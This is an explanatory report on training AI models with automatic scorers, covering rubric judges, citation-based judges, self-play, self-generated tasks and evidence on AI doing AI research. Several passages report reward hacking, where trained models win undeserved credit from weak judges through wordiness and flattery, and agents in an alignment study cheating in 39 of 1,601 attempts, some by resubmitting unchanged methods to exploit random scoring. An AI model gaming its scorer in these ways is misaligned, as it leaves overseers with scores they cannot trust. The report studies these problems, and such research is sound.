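By the end of training, most of the new credit the weak judge gave in both subjects was undeserved. On a separate medical benchmark, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but nothing in the weak judge's rewards indicated a problem. The judges made similar mistakes at every stage. About a third of the false credits came from criteria with two requirements where the answer met only one, and another fifth came from answers that were on the right topic but didn't meet the criterion. KataGo lost in much the same way to an adversary that trained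 against it.

A better judge only partly solved the problem. With the strong judge, outside models preferred the trained model's answers when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded including particular content, so an answer could score well by including everything, even if that made it worse to read. The final judges were all models, although as a panel they agreed with human graders about as often as human graders agree with one another.

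Other researchers have found the same tendencies. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and wordiness among the ways models exploit judges. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the problem by having a second, stronger judge from another model family grade the responses every 20 training steps, to show when its scores diverge from the first judge's.

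### Research plans and human experts

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, applied rubric training to research. A language model extracted a research goal from each of 6,872 machine-learning papers, along with ten criteria that a good plan for reaching it should meet. Another model, with 30 billion parameters, then learned to write such plans. A frozen copy of it judged the plans and could see the criteria, which made grading a plan easier than writing one. The reward was the share of criteria that the plan met, minus 1 if the plan exceeded 750 words. Without the word limit, the plans grew much longer, since a longer plan has more chances to satisfy a criterion.

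Unlike most work of this kind, the study ended with independent human judgement. Twenty-five experts spent a total of 225 hours comparing plans from the original and trained models for 100 research goals, with three experts assessing each pair. They preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time and gave them an average score of 7.89 on a ten-point scale, compared with 7.31 for the original model's plans.

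| Criterion | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Meets the requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to produce better results | 73.4% |
| Sound experiments | 72.5% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible | 36.4% |

So human judges confirmed the gain, but the plans also got worse in a way that the frozen judge used for training missed. That judge scored the plans steadily higher for economy of cost and effort as training went on, while a stronger outside model marked them down on this and the experts found them less feasible. The two models' overall scores began to diverge at about step 120, and Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100 for their main results.

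That choice depended on having a stronger model to consult. Goel and colleagues note that a laboratory training a frontier model would have no stronger model and would need human experts during development. Automated panels are a noisy substitute. A panel of three leading models agreed with the experts at a Cohen's kappa of 0.297, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Such a panel may detect an average improvement across many plans but often be wrong about individual ones.

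The experts also judged only the plans, and nobody carried out the research to check whether the plans they said would probably lead to better outcomes did so. Kwan and colleagues later used rubric rewards in a system that also invents its own tasks. This raised a smaller model's score on research plans from the same source, from 32.4 to 45.4. A language model graded that test, so it provides less independent evidence than the expert study.

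### Training on citations

Another approach scores a model against the scientific community's past reactions to papers. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, built 720,341 pairs of papers from 2.1 million published through 2024. Both papers in a pair came from the same field and period, but one had significantly more citations. A model called Scientific Judge read only the titles and abstracts and learned to pick the more cited paper. It received a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one, so the check was exact even though citations are an imperfect measure of scientific value.

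Training a 30-billion-parameter model in this way raised its accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the same paper in both orders. On papers from 2025, after the training period, it scored 83.1%. It also picked the paper with the higher peer-review score in 88.5% of pairs submitted to a major machine-learning conference. A smaller improvement remained when the papers came from similar authors or covered similar topics, so the model had learned something about what researchers value beyond famous names and popular subjects.

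GPT-5.4, with no special training, scored 81.6% on the main test. The difference of 1.1 points on 1,000 pairs could be due to chance. A large general model may already be capable of much of this kind of judgement, and the extra training may mainly help smaller models catch up. The test is also easier than many real choices between research projects, because the gap in citations within each pair is large.

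Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train Scientific Thinker, which reads a paper and proposes a follow-up idea. The model writes several ideas, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is its share of wins. If four ideas win three, two, one and none of their comparisons, their rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and the formula gives them advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. As in self-play, the average share of wins is always 50% and there is always something to learn. But the scores are only relative, so the best of four poor ideas still receives a positive advantage.

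The larger Thinker's ideas beat those of the same model before training in 81.5% of comparisons, and in 83.0% for papers published after the training period. Three other language models judged the comparisons. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody tested the ideas experimentally. The evidence that models can learn to predict citations is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they can learn to produce valuable research.

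Models also have trouble judging a single proposal on its own. Chen and colleagues describe SoundnessBench, a set of 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, with reviewers' ratings of their soundness. Twelve leading models were consistently too optimistic about the proposals. This is compatible with Scientific Judge's success, because a judge that overrates everything can still pick the better of two papers. Uniform optimism would not harm training, since subtracting the group's mean score removes it, but it would matter when a laboratory had to decide whether any proposal deserved a month of computing time. A preference for longer or more fashionable proposals would remain after the subtraction, because it raises some scores more than others.

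Scientific Judge's accuracy on papers from the year after its training data suggests that scientific preferences change slowly enough for some prediction. Patel's example of picking out the scaling-laws paper in 2015 is harder for a judge trained on citations, because the paper's importance depended on laboratories later building far larger models. Tong and colleagues note that some influential papers attract few citations at first, so a judge trained on early counts would learn to rank them low. Yu and colleagues regard a reward that captures novelty or scientific impact as an unsolved problem.

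Chen and colleagues separate judging a proposed direction from deciding which questions to consider. Better scorers can help with judging directions, but to decide which questions to consider, a researcher may have to notice that a question is no longer worth pursuing even though work on it still scores well. Scientific Thinker's task leaves out most of this decision because every idea starts from someone else's highly cited paper.

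## Self-generated training data in games and in research

Training with a scorer requires a supply of problems to grade. A Go program creates its own practice positions by playing. Self-play also keeps those positions at a suitable level of difficulty, which may be harder to reproduce outside games than the supply of problems.

### An equal opponent as a teacher

Suppose a chess program rated 1,000 practises only against a fixed opponent rated 2,000. On the Elo scale its expected score is 1/(1 + 10^((2,000 − 1,000)/400)), or 0.3%, so it almost always loses and learns very little from the results. If it somehow reached 3,000, its expected score would be 99.7% and it would again learn very little. Against a copy of itself, its expected score is 50% at any rating, and the opponent improves at the same rate as the program. Self-play therefore produces a curriculum (a series of tasks that gets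 harder as the learner improves) without a teacher.

An even score between two copies of a program does not prove progress, because copies that learn nothing also split their games. It is also weak evidence of progress if each version beats the last. In rock-paper-scissors, a program trained against one that favours rock learns to favour paper, the next learns to favour scissors, and the one after that returns to rock.

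### What game theory guarantees

A game is zero-sum if one player's gains always equal the other's losses. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that every such game with two players and a finite number of strategies has a value, v. If A lists the first player's payoffs, and x and y are the probabilities with which the two players choose their strategies, then:

max_x min_y xᵀAy = min_y max_x xᵀAy = v

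The left side is the best average result the first player can secure against an opponent who responds perfectly. The middle is the lowest average result the second player can hold the first player to. Because the two are equal, each player has an equilibrium strategy that nobody can beat on average. In a game that treats both players alike, v is zero. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each option a third of the time, which breaks even on average against anyone.

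The theorem guarantees that such a strategy exists, but KataGo's training method did not find it. Programmers can avoid the rock-paper-scissors cycle by training a program against a mixture of its past versions instead of only the latest.

With three players, an equilibrium strategy no longer protects the person who uses it. Suppose three people each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them $1. If all three choose at random, nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if two of them always show heads, even without planning it together, the one who still chooses at random is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of $1 a round.

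Self-play has a different problem when the players share interests. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or if both keep right. A program that practises with copies of itself may settle on keeping left and never crash, but that doesn't show how well it will drive in a country where people keep right.

### Poker, StarCraft and Diplomacy

Self-play can succeed without the two-player guarantee. In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm announced Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker. It learned a basic strategy in eight days of self-play on a single 64-core server, without human games, and improved on that strategy by looking ahead during play. Over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, it won about 4.8 big blinds (the larger of poker's two compulsory bets) per 100 hands, after a statistical correction for luck. A method designed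 for two players probably worked with six partly because poker's rules forbid collusion and because most players fold early, so many hands come down to two people.

DeepMind did not rely on plain self-play to train AlphaStar, even though one-on-one StarCraft II is a two-player zero-sum game. The program first learned to imitate people from nearly a million recorded games, and imitation alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. DeepMind then trained it in a league of opponents to keep it from cycling among strategies without improving. The main agents trained to beat every agent in the league, including past versions. Other agents, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. DeepMind placed the version produced after 44 days of this training above 99.8% of players. League training also drew on human games, penalising agents for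 straying too far from human play.

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe, and they usually need allies to do well. In 2021, researchers at Facebook trained a program called DORA to play a version without conversation, using no human data. It was superhuman in a two-player variant, but in the seven-player game it learned conventions that fitted badly with those of programs trained on human games. The company's later programs used self-play but stayed close to moves people were likely to make.

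One of these was Cicero, which the company, by then called Meta, announced in 2022. Cicero also had to negotiate in writing, which it learned from the messages in about 40,000 human games. In 40 games of an online league with 82 human opponents, it scored more than twice the average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once. Papers on self-play sometimes leave out this reliance on people. In their paper on SCOPE, for example, Kwan and colleagues list StarCraft and Diplomacy among the games that programs mastered entirely through self-generated experience.

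Human data served different purposes in StarCraft and Diplomacy. In StarCraft, it mainly gave training a workable start, which more computing power or a better method might make unnecessary. In Diplomacy, the program used it to learn which of several workable conventions its partners followed, which it could not learn from any amount of practice with copies of itself. Research also depends on conventions, such as what counts as an important question or a convincing experiment. AI systems that practised research only with one another might agree on standards that human scientists don't share.

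### Language models that set their own problems

In self-play for language models, the opponent sets problems instead of making moves. The usual cycle has five steps.

1. A proposer writes a task.
2. A filter discards tasks that are unusable.
3. A solver makes several attempts at each remaining task.
4. A scorer marks the attempts.
5. Reinforcement learning rewards the solver for good answers and the proposer for tasks of suitable difficulty.

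*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model both to propose tasks and to solve them, and uses Python to filter the tasks and score the answers. Each task involves a program, an input and the resulting output. The solver sees two of these and has to work out the third. If the program is the missing part, the solver instead sees several input-output pairs and a short description. The system runs each proposed program twice in Python and rejects it if it fails, uses forbidden packages or gives different outputs. The only example the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

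The proposer's reward sets the difficulty of the tasks, as an equal opponent does in a self-play game. In Absolute Zero it is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails. This reward is highest for tasks that the solver almost never solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, trained separate models as Challenger and Solver, and rewarded the Challenger most when half of the Solver's attempts gave its most common answer. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) gives the formula as 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is that share of attempts.

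| Success rate, or share giving the most common answer | Absolute Zero reward | R-Zero reward |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Both rewards push the proposer towards harder tasks as the solver improves. *Dr. Zero* (2026) describes the same effect in a system that searches for information, where simple questions bring the proposer less and less reward. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), the challenger trains for five steps and then the solver trains for ten. The solver's accuracy falls sharply with each new batch of questions.

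*OpenSIR* (Kwan, Leang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to mathematics problems without an outside checker. Its model starts from the question "What is 1+1?" and treats its own most common answer as correct. The reward for a problem is highest when about 70% of the model's attempts agree, with a further reward if the problem is unlike earlier ones. SCOPE, which uses rubric rewards and also invents its own tasks, covers open-ended work such as planning and writing. Its Challenger writes tasks from Wikipedia articles that the Solver doesn't see, so the Solver has to search for the information. A frozen copy of the original model writes the rubrics and grades the answers.

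| System | Starting model | What people supplied | Change in average score | Where gains stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Python and one trivial program | 40.2 to 50.4 in mathematics and coding | a smaller model levelled off after about 200 steps |
| R-Zero | Qwen3-4B-Base | no tasks or answers | up 6.49 points in mathematics | small gains or losses on models with more prior training |
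| OpenSIR | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | one trivial problem | 25.6 to 29.6 in mathematics | levelled off after extended training |
| SCOPE | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Wikipedia articles | 24.4 to 34.8 on open-ended tasks | gains of 6.5, 2.1 and 1.8 points over three rounds |

The gains are not comparable across rows because the tests differ. All four systems began with models trained on enormous amounts of human text, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from random play. "Zero data" in this literature therefore means only that people supplied no practice tasks. Absolute Zero's results suggest that the starting model matters a great deal, since the gain was 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and 13.2 for one with 14 billion.

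Models that companies have already trained heavily on human tasks are a harder test for self-generated data. On one such model, Qwen3-8B, Kwan and colleagues found that Absolute Zero lowered the average mathematics score from 73.8 to 71.8 and R-Zero lowered it to 71.1, while OpenSIR raised it to 76.2. OpenSIR is their own method, so an independent replication would be useful. They think the other two methods did worse because a proposer without a reward for variety keeps returning to familiar kinds of problem. When they removed that reward from OpenSIR, the number of mathematical concepts in its problems fell from 5,914 to 3,328, and most of the improvement disappeared.

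OpenSIR also shows why hard problems are difficult to generate. Kwan and colleagues tried accepting problems on which as few as 10% of the model's attempts agreed on an answer, instead of 50%. The problems got harder, but the share whose reference answer matched GPT-5's fell from 71% to 42%, and the trained model was barely better than the one they started with. A solver that fails can't easily distinguish a difficult problem from an invalid one. Go avoids this difficulty because every position that arises in a legal game is a valid problem.

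The proposer has to keep learning as well. When SCOPE froze its proposer, the Challenger, after the first round, the Solver's average rubric score on the Challenger's tasks rose to 0.71 by the third round, compared with 0.48 when both kept training. The tasks had become too easy, and the Solver gained only 0.8 points over those two rounds instead of 3.4. In a related experiment, Yu and colleagues repeatedly trained a mathematics model on answers it had selected itself, and the gains also faded. The model's score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round, but further training helped little or made it worse.

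### Why the loop can collapse

Training on self-generated data can also destroy abilities that a model already had. Chen and colleagues call collapse the default when either the filter on new tasks or the link between rewards and reality fails, but the study they cite supports a narrower conclusion. That study, *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), varied the filter and the reward separately in a system much like Absolute Zero. The strict filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. The solver's reward came either from the correct output or from agreement among its 16 attempts.

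The experiments used Python programs and a miniature language with 15 operations, in which every accepted program outputs exactly one whole number. The table gives accuracy after training.

| Filter | Solver's reward | Python | Miniature language |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| on | correct output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| on | agreement | 0.67 | 0.60–0.63 |
| off | correct output | below 0.01 | 0.50–0.58 |
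| off | agreement | below 0.01 | 0.18–0.38 |

Training was stable with the filter on, even when the reward never used the correct answer, but every Python run collapsed with it off. If all 16 attempts give the same wrong answer, each receives the full agreement reward, so nothing pushes the model toward a different answer. Rewards based on the correct output failed for a different reason; the proposer began writing programs whose output depended on chance or on how Python displays numbers, which left no reliable answer to learn. In the miniature language, which rules out such programs, solvers with correct-output rewards stayed near their starting level.

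When the filter let through 20% of invalid programs, accuracy on the training task was still 0.65, but at 40% it was only 0.004. The average score across several kinds of test did not reflect the failure at the 40% setting, where it stayed slightly above its starting level. Learning eventually stopped even with the strict filter. Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposed tasks entered the pool, and learning ended once the solver had exhausted the old ones.

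Pu and colleagues tested one 4-billion-parameter model on short programs, so the exact thresholds may not apply elsewhere. Even a sound filter may not always be enough. Chen and colleagues describe separate experiments in which a coding model's pass rate rose and then collapsed, even though its rewards came from genuine tests. The filter's large contribution is more worrying for research, because Python can reject an ambiguous program in seconds, while a laboratory may need months to discover that a research question was ambiguous.

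SCOPE's filter, a language model, checks that each task refers to identifiable things and relates to its source article. Without this check, the Challenger drifted towards generic tasks, and the Solver finished slightly below its starting level. Without a penalty for long answers, the Solver finished almost five points below that level. Models can therefore do some of the filtering for open-ended work, at least over three rounds. *J-Zero* (2026) trains the judge alongside the challenger and solver, since a judge that never improves could limit what the other two learn.

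### The opponent's part in research

In self-play, the opponent is as skilled as the learner, but research problems don't adjust to the researcher's skill. A disease doesn't become easier to understand because the researcher is a beginner, and the remaining questions in a field may get harder much faster than its researchers improve. Teachers deal with this by giving students problems of known difficulty, but nobody can do that with unsolved problems.

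Competition between rival ideas can stay even, as it did in Scientific Thinker's training, but a bad idea can still win if the others are worse. A laboratory could instead use its best existing result as the opponent that each new training method has to beat. This standard is absolute and rises with progress, but the next improvement may be far out of reach, and each attempt requires a training run.

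A critic that looks for errors is more like an opponent in Go. Mathematics uses a similar setup, in which one model proposes conjectures, another tries to prove them and a proof checker verifies the proofs. Chen and colleagues list theorem proving among the fields where self-play works remarkably well. In most sciences, a critic can object to a claim just as easily, but settling the dispute requires an experiment.

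### Building practice environments

AI companies therefore build many of the tasks their models practice on. A training environment for a language model consists of a simulated workspace, actions the model can take there, tasks, and a scorer. An environment for software work might contain a program with a known bug, tools for editing and running it, and hidden tests that the repaired program must pass. The builders also have to check that the model sometimes succeeds and that it can't earn a high score by cheating.

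Trajectory Labs builds environments for several leading AI companies, and its chief executive, Peter McIntyre, told Transformer that a lack of human experts severely limits this work. It makes environments that train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Writing the tasks requires specialists in attacking AI systems, and few good ones are available to hire. McIntyre warned that rushing the work produces "slop". He has first-hand experience of the problem, but his company sells expert-built environments and benefits if customers believe they are hard to make.

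Tom Reed, the former GovAI researcher, argues more broadly that much of the knowledge environments would have to contain has never been written down. AI researchers use this tacit knowledge to judge which experiment to run, coordinate dozens of projects and keep enormous computing clusters working. Other knowledge doesn't exist yet because nobody has run the studies. Reed doubts that recording experts at work would solve this quickly. Even if every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained the job aloud, he suspects that a company would need months of recordings to begin, and that the first attempt to train on them would fail. He expects delays like this to stretch a rapid takeoff by several years.

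The shortage of training data may be less severe in AI research than in other fields. AI companies already employ the experts, much of the work is code that a computer can test, and the companies have increased their spending on outside data to billions of dollars a year. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects the market to find a way around the shortage.

Models can also create some of their own training tasks, as Absolute Zero and SCOPE show. Two of three starting models scored higher on average across eight open-ended benchmarks when trained on SCOPE's self-made tasks than when trained on about 9,000 curated prompts, and the third scored nearly the same. Chen and colleagues describe other systems that turn an agent's failures into new computer-use practice tasks, or create coding tasks aimed at the agent's weaknesses.

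These systems build tasks for skills that are fairly easy to specify, and models are still poor at evaluating work in some respects. When a model writes both a program and its tests, the tests can share the program's mistakes. Rewards designed by models often contain errors because the models misunderstood the environment. On SkillsBench, a benchmark also covered in the survey by Chen and colleagues, instructions written by people raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 points, while instructions written by language models brought no measurable gain. This supports Reed's claim that experts know useful things that models don't, but it also shows that experts can write some of this knowledge down when asked.

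Reed's point about missing studies is partly about the cost of trials. An AI system that runs experiments creates new data as fast as its computing budget allows. Research also generates new questions as it answers old ones. Chen and colleagues trace this in on-policy self-distillation, a method in which a model with extra information teaches a copy of itself that lacks this information. The topic did not exist before 2026, but by July it had dozens of papers and a survey. Researchers found first that the method destabilised models that reason at length, and then that the copy was learning the teacher's style more than its skill. Each finding gave other researchers something to explain or fix.

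A stream of questions doesn't come sorted by difficulty or value, so it still isn't a curriculum. Records of earlier research may help an AI system choose among the questions, but a study cited by Chen and colleagues found that such records had mixed effects. Notes on previous failures sped up work on open-ended tasks but could also keep a capable agent from trying anything outside the approach that had failed.

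## How far AI has come in AI research

If programs mastered Go quickly because they could play many games and score each one exactly, AI systems should improve faster at research tasks that can be scored automatically than at those people have to judge. By late 2026 there was enough evidence to check this roughly, though much of it comes from AI companies that measured their own systems, and the outside studies are small.

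### Tasks with an automatic score

Anthropic gives each new version of its Claude models the same research task. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. It repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

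Anthropic warns against reading much into the multiple, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. A 52-fold gain here doesn't mean the company can train real models 52 times faster. The human figure is also for one working day, so it doesn't show what an expert could reach in a week. The improvement between versions of Claude is better evidence, since every version faced the same task.

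Other automatically scored tests show similar growth. In CORE-Bench, a system gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. The success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the test's ceiling fifteen months later. On METR's software tasks, the 50% time horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. These tests mostly measure engineering, which is necessary for research but only part of it.

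In April 2026 Anthropic reported a longer project in which Claude agents studied how a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97%, using about $18,000 of computing and 800 hours of combined work, roughly ten times what two people work in a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

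### Automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied this approach to ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in AI models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Two of the three worked at Anthropic or in its fellows programme. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 followed the same procedure for each behaviour.

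1. Four agents survey the published research and write a shared summary.
2. Five others each propose a training method and describe it in a short paper before they see any results.
3. A monitoring model reads the code and rejects methods that use test data or copy answers from a stronger model.
4. The approved program trains a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model and posts the result on a leaderboard, and the agent tries again.

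The agents continued for up to 48 hours. They never saw the test questions, but they could see their scores on three to five benchmarks. Each benchmark's score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If the untrained model scores 0.6 and the trained one 0.8, the method has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 50% of the gap on one benchmark and 2% on another has an ordinary average of 26% but a geometric mean of 10%.

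The best methods reduced all ten bad behaviours. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not been optimising for, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke these behaviours, the trained models did better in almost every case. Scoring on more than one benchmark mattered, because methods tuned on a single benchmark didn't generalise.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But each researcher had at most eight hours and one attempt, while the agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150. The highest of many noisy scores exaggerates a method's quality. If 150 equally good methods each received one score with normally distributed noise, the top score would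 be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore see the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods, rather than as a direct comparison with people. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour paid to people.

A second experiment is more relevant to research taste. The team started 30 new runs from the human ideas, and these did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. This suggests that human guidance adds little when the score defines success, though the agents in both groups had read a summary of human researchers' findings. The agents mostly improved on familiar methods. On flattery, 98% of their proposals used the same basic technique, and their ideas became slightly less varied during the runs while their scores kept rising.

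The team found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping random variation would give it a higher score. None of the 39 became a reported result.

These tasks were convenient in two of the ways Go is, since each trial took about half an hour and a program scored it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect slower progress on failures that appear only after an AI system has worked for days, because each test would take far longer. They did try a more realistic case, in which Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The score covered only the same ten behaviours.

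### Questions without an automatic score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work that no program could grade. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked its authors to review the agent's result as if for a conference. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the question.

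Ordinary peer review is a weaker test. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent the same submissions to two committees, the results implied that a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many machine-written papers and announce only the successes. In 2025, for example, a system called AI Scientist-v2 wrote three papers, and one scored above a workshop's acceptance threshold.

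The shadow evaluation used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether a language model's personality can be broken into traits and controlled by changing the model's parameters. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is losing accuracy because the data have changed. For each, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra money for graphics processors and full web access. Reviewers gave the agent's work low scores on almost everything.

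| Criterion | Personality traits | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a clearer rewrite. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about failures had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but this didn't happen. The literature reviews also impressed both reviewers, who said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

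The difficulties began when those hypotheses failed. In the personality project, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration with three methods, but settled on one after five hours. In the detector project, the agent rejected all six approaches it considered within fourteen hours, using small or artificial datasets. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector was possible. The reviewer called it "a huge leap" to conclude this from a few failed attempts. More than a hundred hours remained, and both agents finished with over half their budget for model use unspent.

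The agents did have a kind of scorer, since they sent their drafts to AI reviewers. One reviewer, a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but it listed the fatal ones alongside minor ones. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could bring fast progress if AI reviewers can judge research reliably. However, both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers recognise good work or reject everything.

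A repeat of the detector project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, failed in much the same way. Sol used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. It did find a real dataset in which the data had changed over time, whereas Opus had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. The study also set a high bar, because the agents had six days to match work on which people had spent months and far more computing. Nobody tested what a human researcher new to the question would produce in six days. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argued that self-driving cars show how slowly AI spreads, conceived the project. The paper discloses that some of its core team are known for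 doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and that their views could have affected the design.

Eric Jang found similar weaknesses when he set up an automated research loop for his Go project. Language models could run the experiments, but according to the Dwarkesh Podcast they struggled to choose the next question and to escape dead ends. This is one engineer's experience, but the models struggled even though the finished Go program could be scored exactly.

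Better agents may produce work that is harder to grade. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that some alignment research is so difficult to supervise that a result could look convincing yet contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. The reviewers in the shadow evaluation had an easy job because the papers were plainly poor, but a polished paper with a subtle mistake would be harder to judge.

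### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement one step at a time. From sessions in early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, it picked 129 moments at which the researcher went off course. Anthropic showed various Claude models the work up to each moment and asked them to propose a next step. Another Claude model, which knew how the session had ended, judged whether that proposal was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, proposed the better step 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

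With 129 moments, a difference of 13 points has a margin of error of about 12 points if the two results are treated as independent samples. The comparison also favours the models, because the researcher had made a poor choice every time. Anthropic also checked 127 moments at which the researcher's choice was strong, and the models won only about 20% of those. With win rates of 64% on the first kind and 20% on the second, Mythos Preview would match the researchers overall only if about two-thirds of their choices were poor. The test therefore gives some evidence that Claude's judgement is improving, but none that it has reached the level of Anthropic's staff.

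A related measure rose much faster. On the most open-ended tasks that staff gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the success rate rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. A Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded. In Anthropic's example of such a task, a software upgrade had crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the crashes to one obscure setting in about two hours, which would normally take two to three days. Claude had to find its own method, but success was easy to recognize because the crashes would stop. "Open-ended" here means that the method is left open, while Kirgis and colleagues also use it to cover deciding what would count as an answer.

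### Measures of a whole laboratory

Company-wide figures cover real work rather than artificial tests, but they mix scored and unscored work. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI collaborates under close direction, while at AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

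Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5, where the system would also have to identify the problem. The index therefore shows people handing over larger pieces of work while still deciding what most of those pieces are.

Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method. The share could also rise without Claude taking over work that people used to lead. Staff already use Claude for jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, including more than 800 fixes in one month that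 an engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. If a laboratory has 99 tasks led by people and one led by AI, adding 34 AI-led tasks raises the AI-led share from 1% to 26%.

Estimates of how much faster Claude makes the company's work vary widely.

| Measure | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | second quarter of 2026 | 8 times |
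| Staff estimates of their own output, compared with using no AI | March 2026 | about 4 times |
| Anthropic's judgement of its research speed | August 2026 | less than 2 times |

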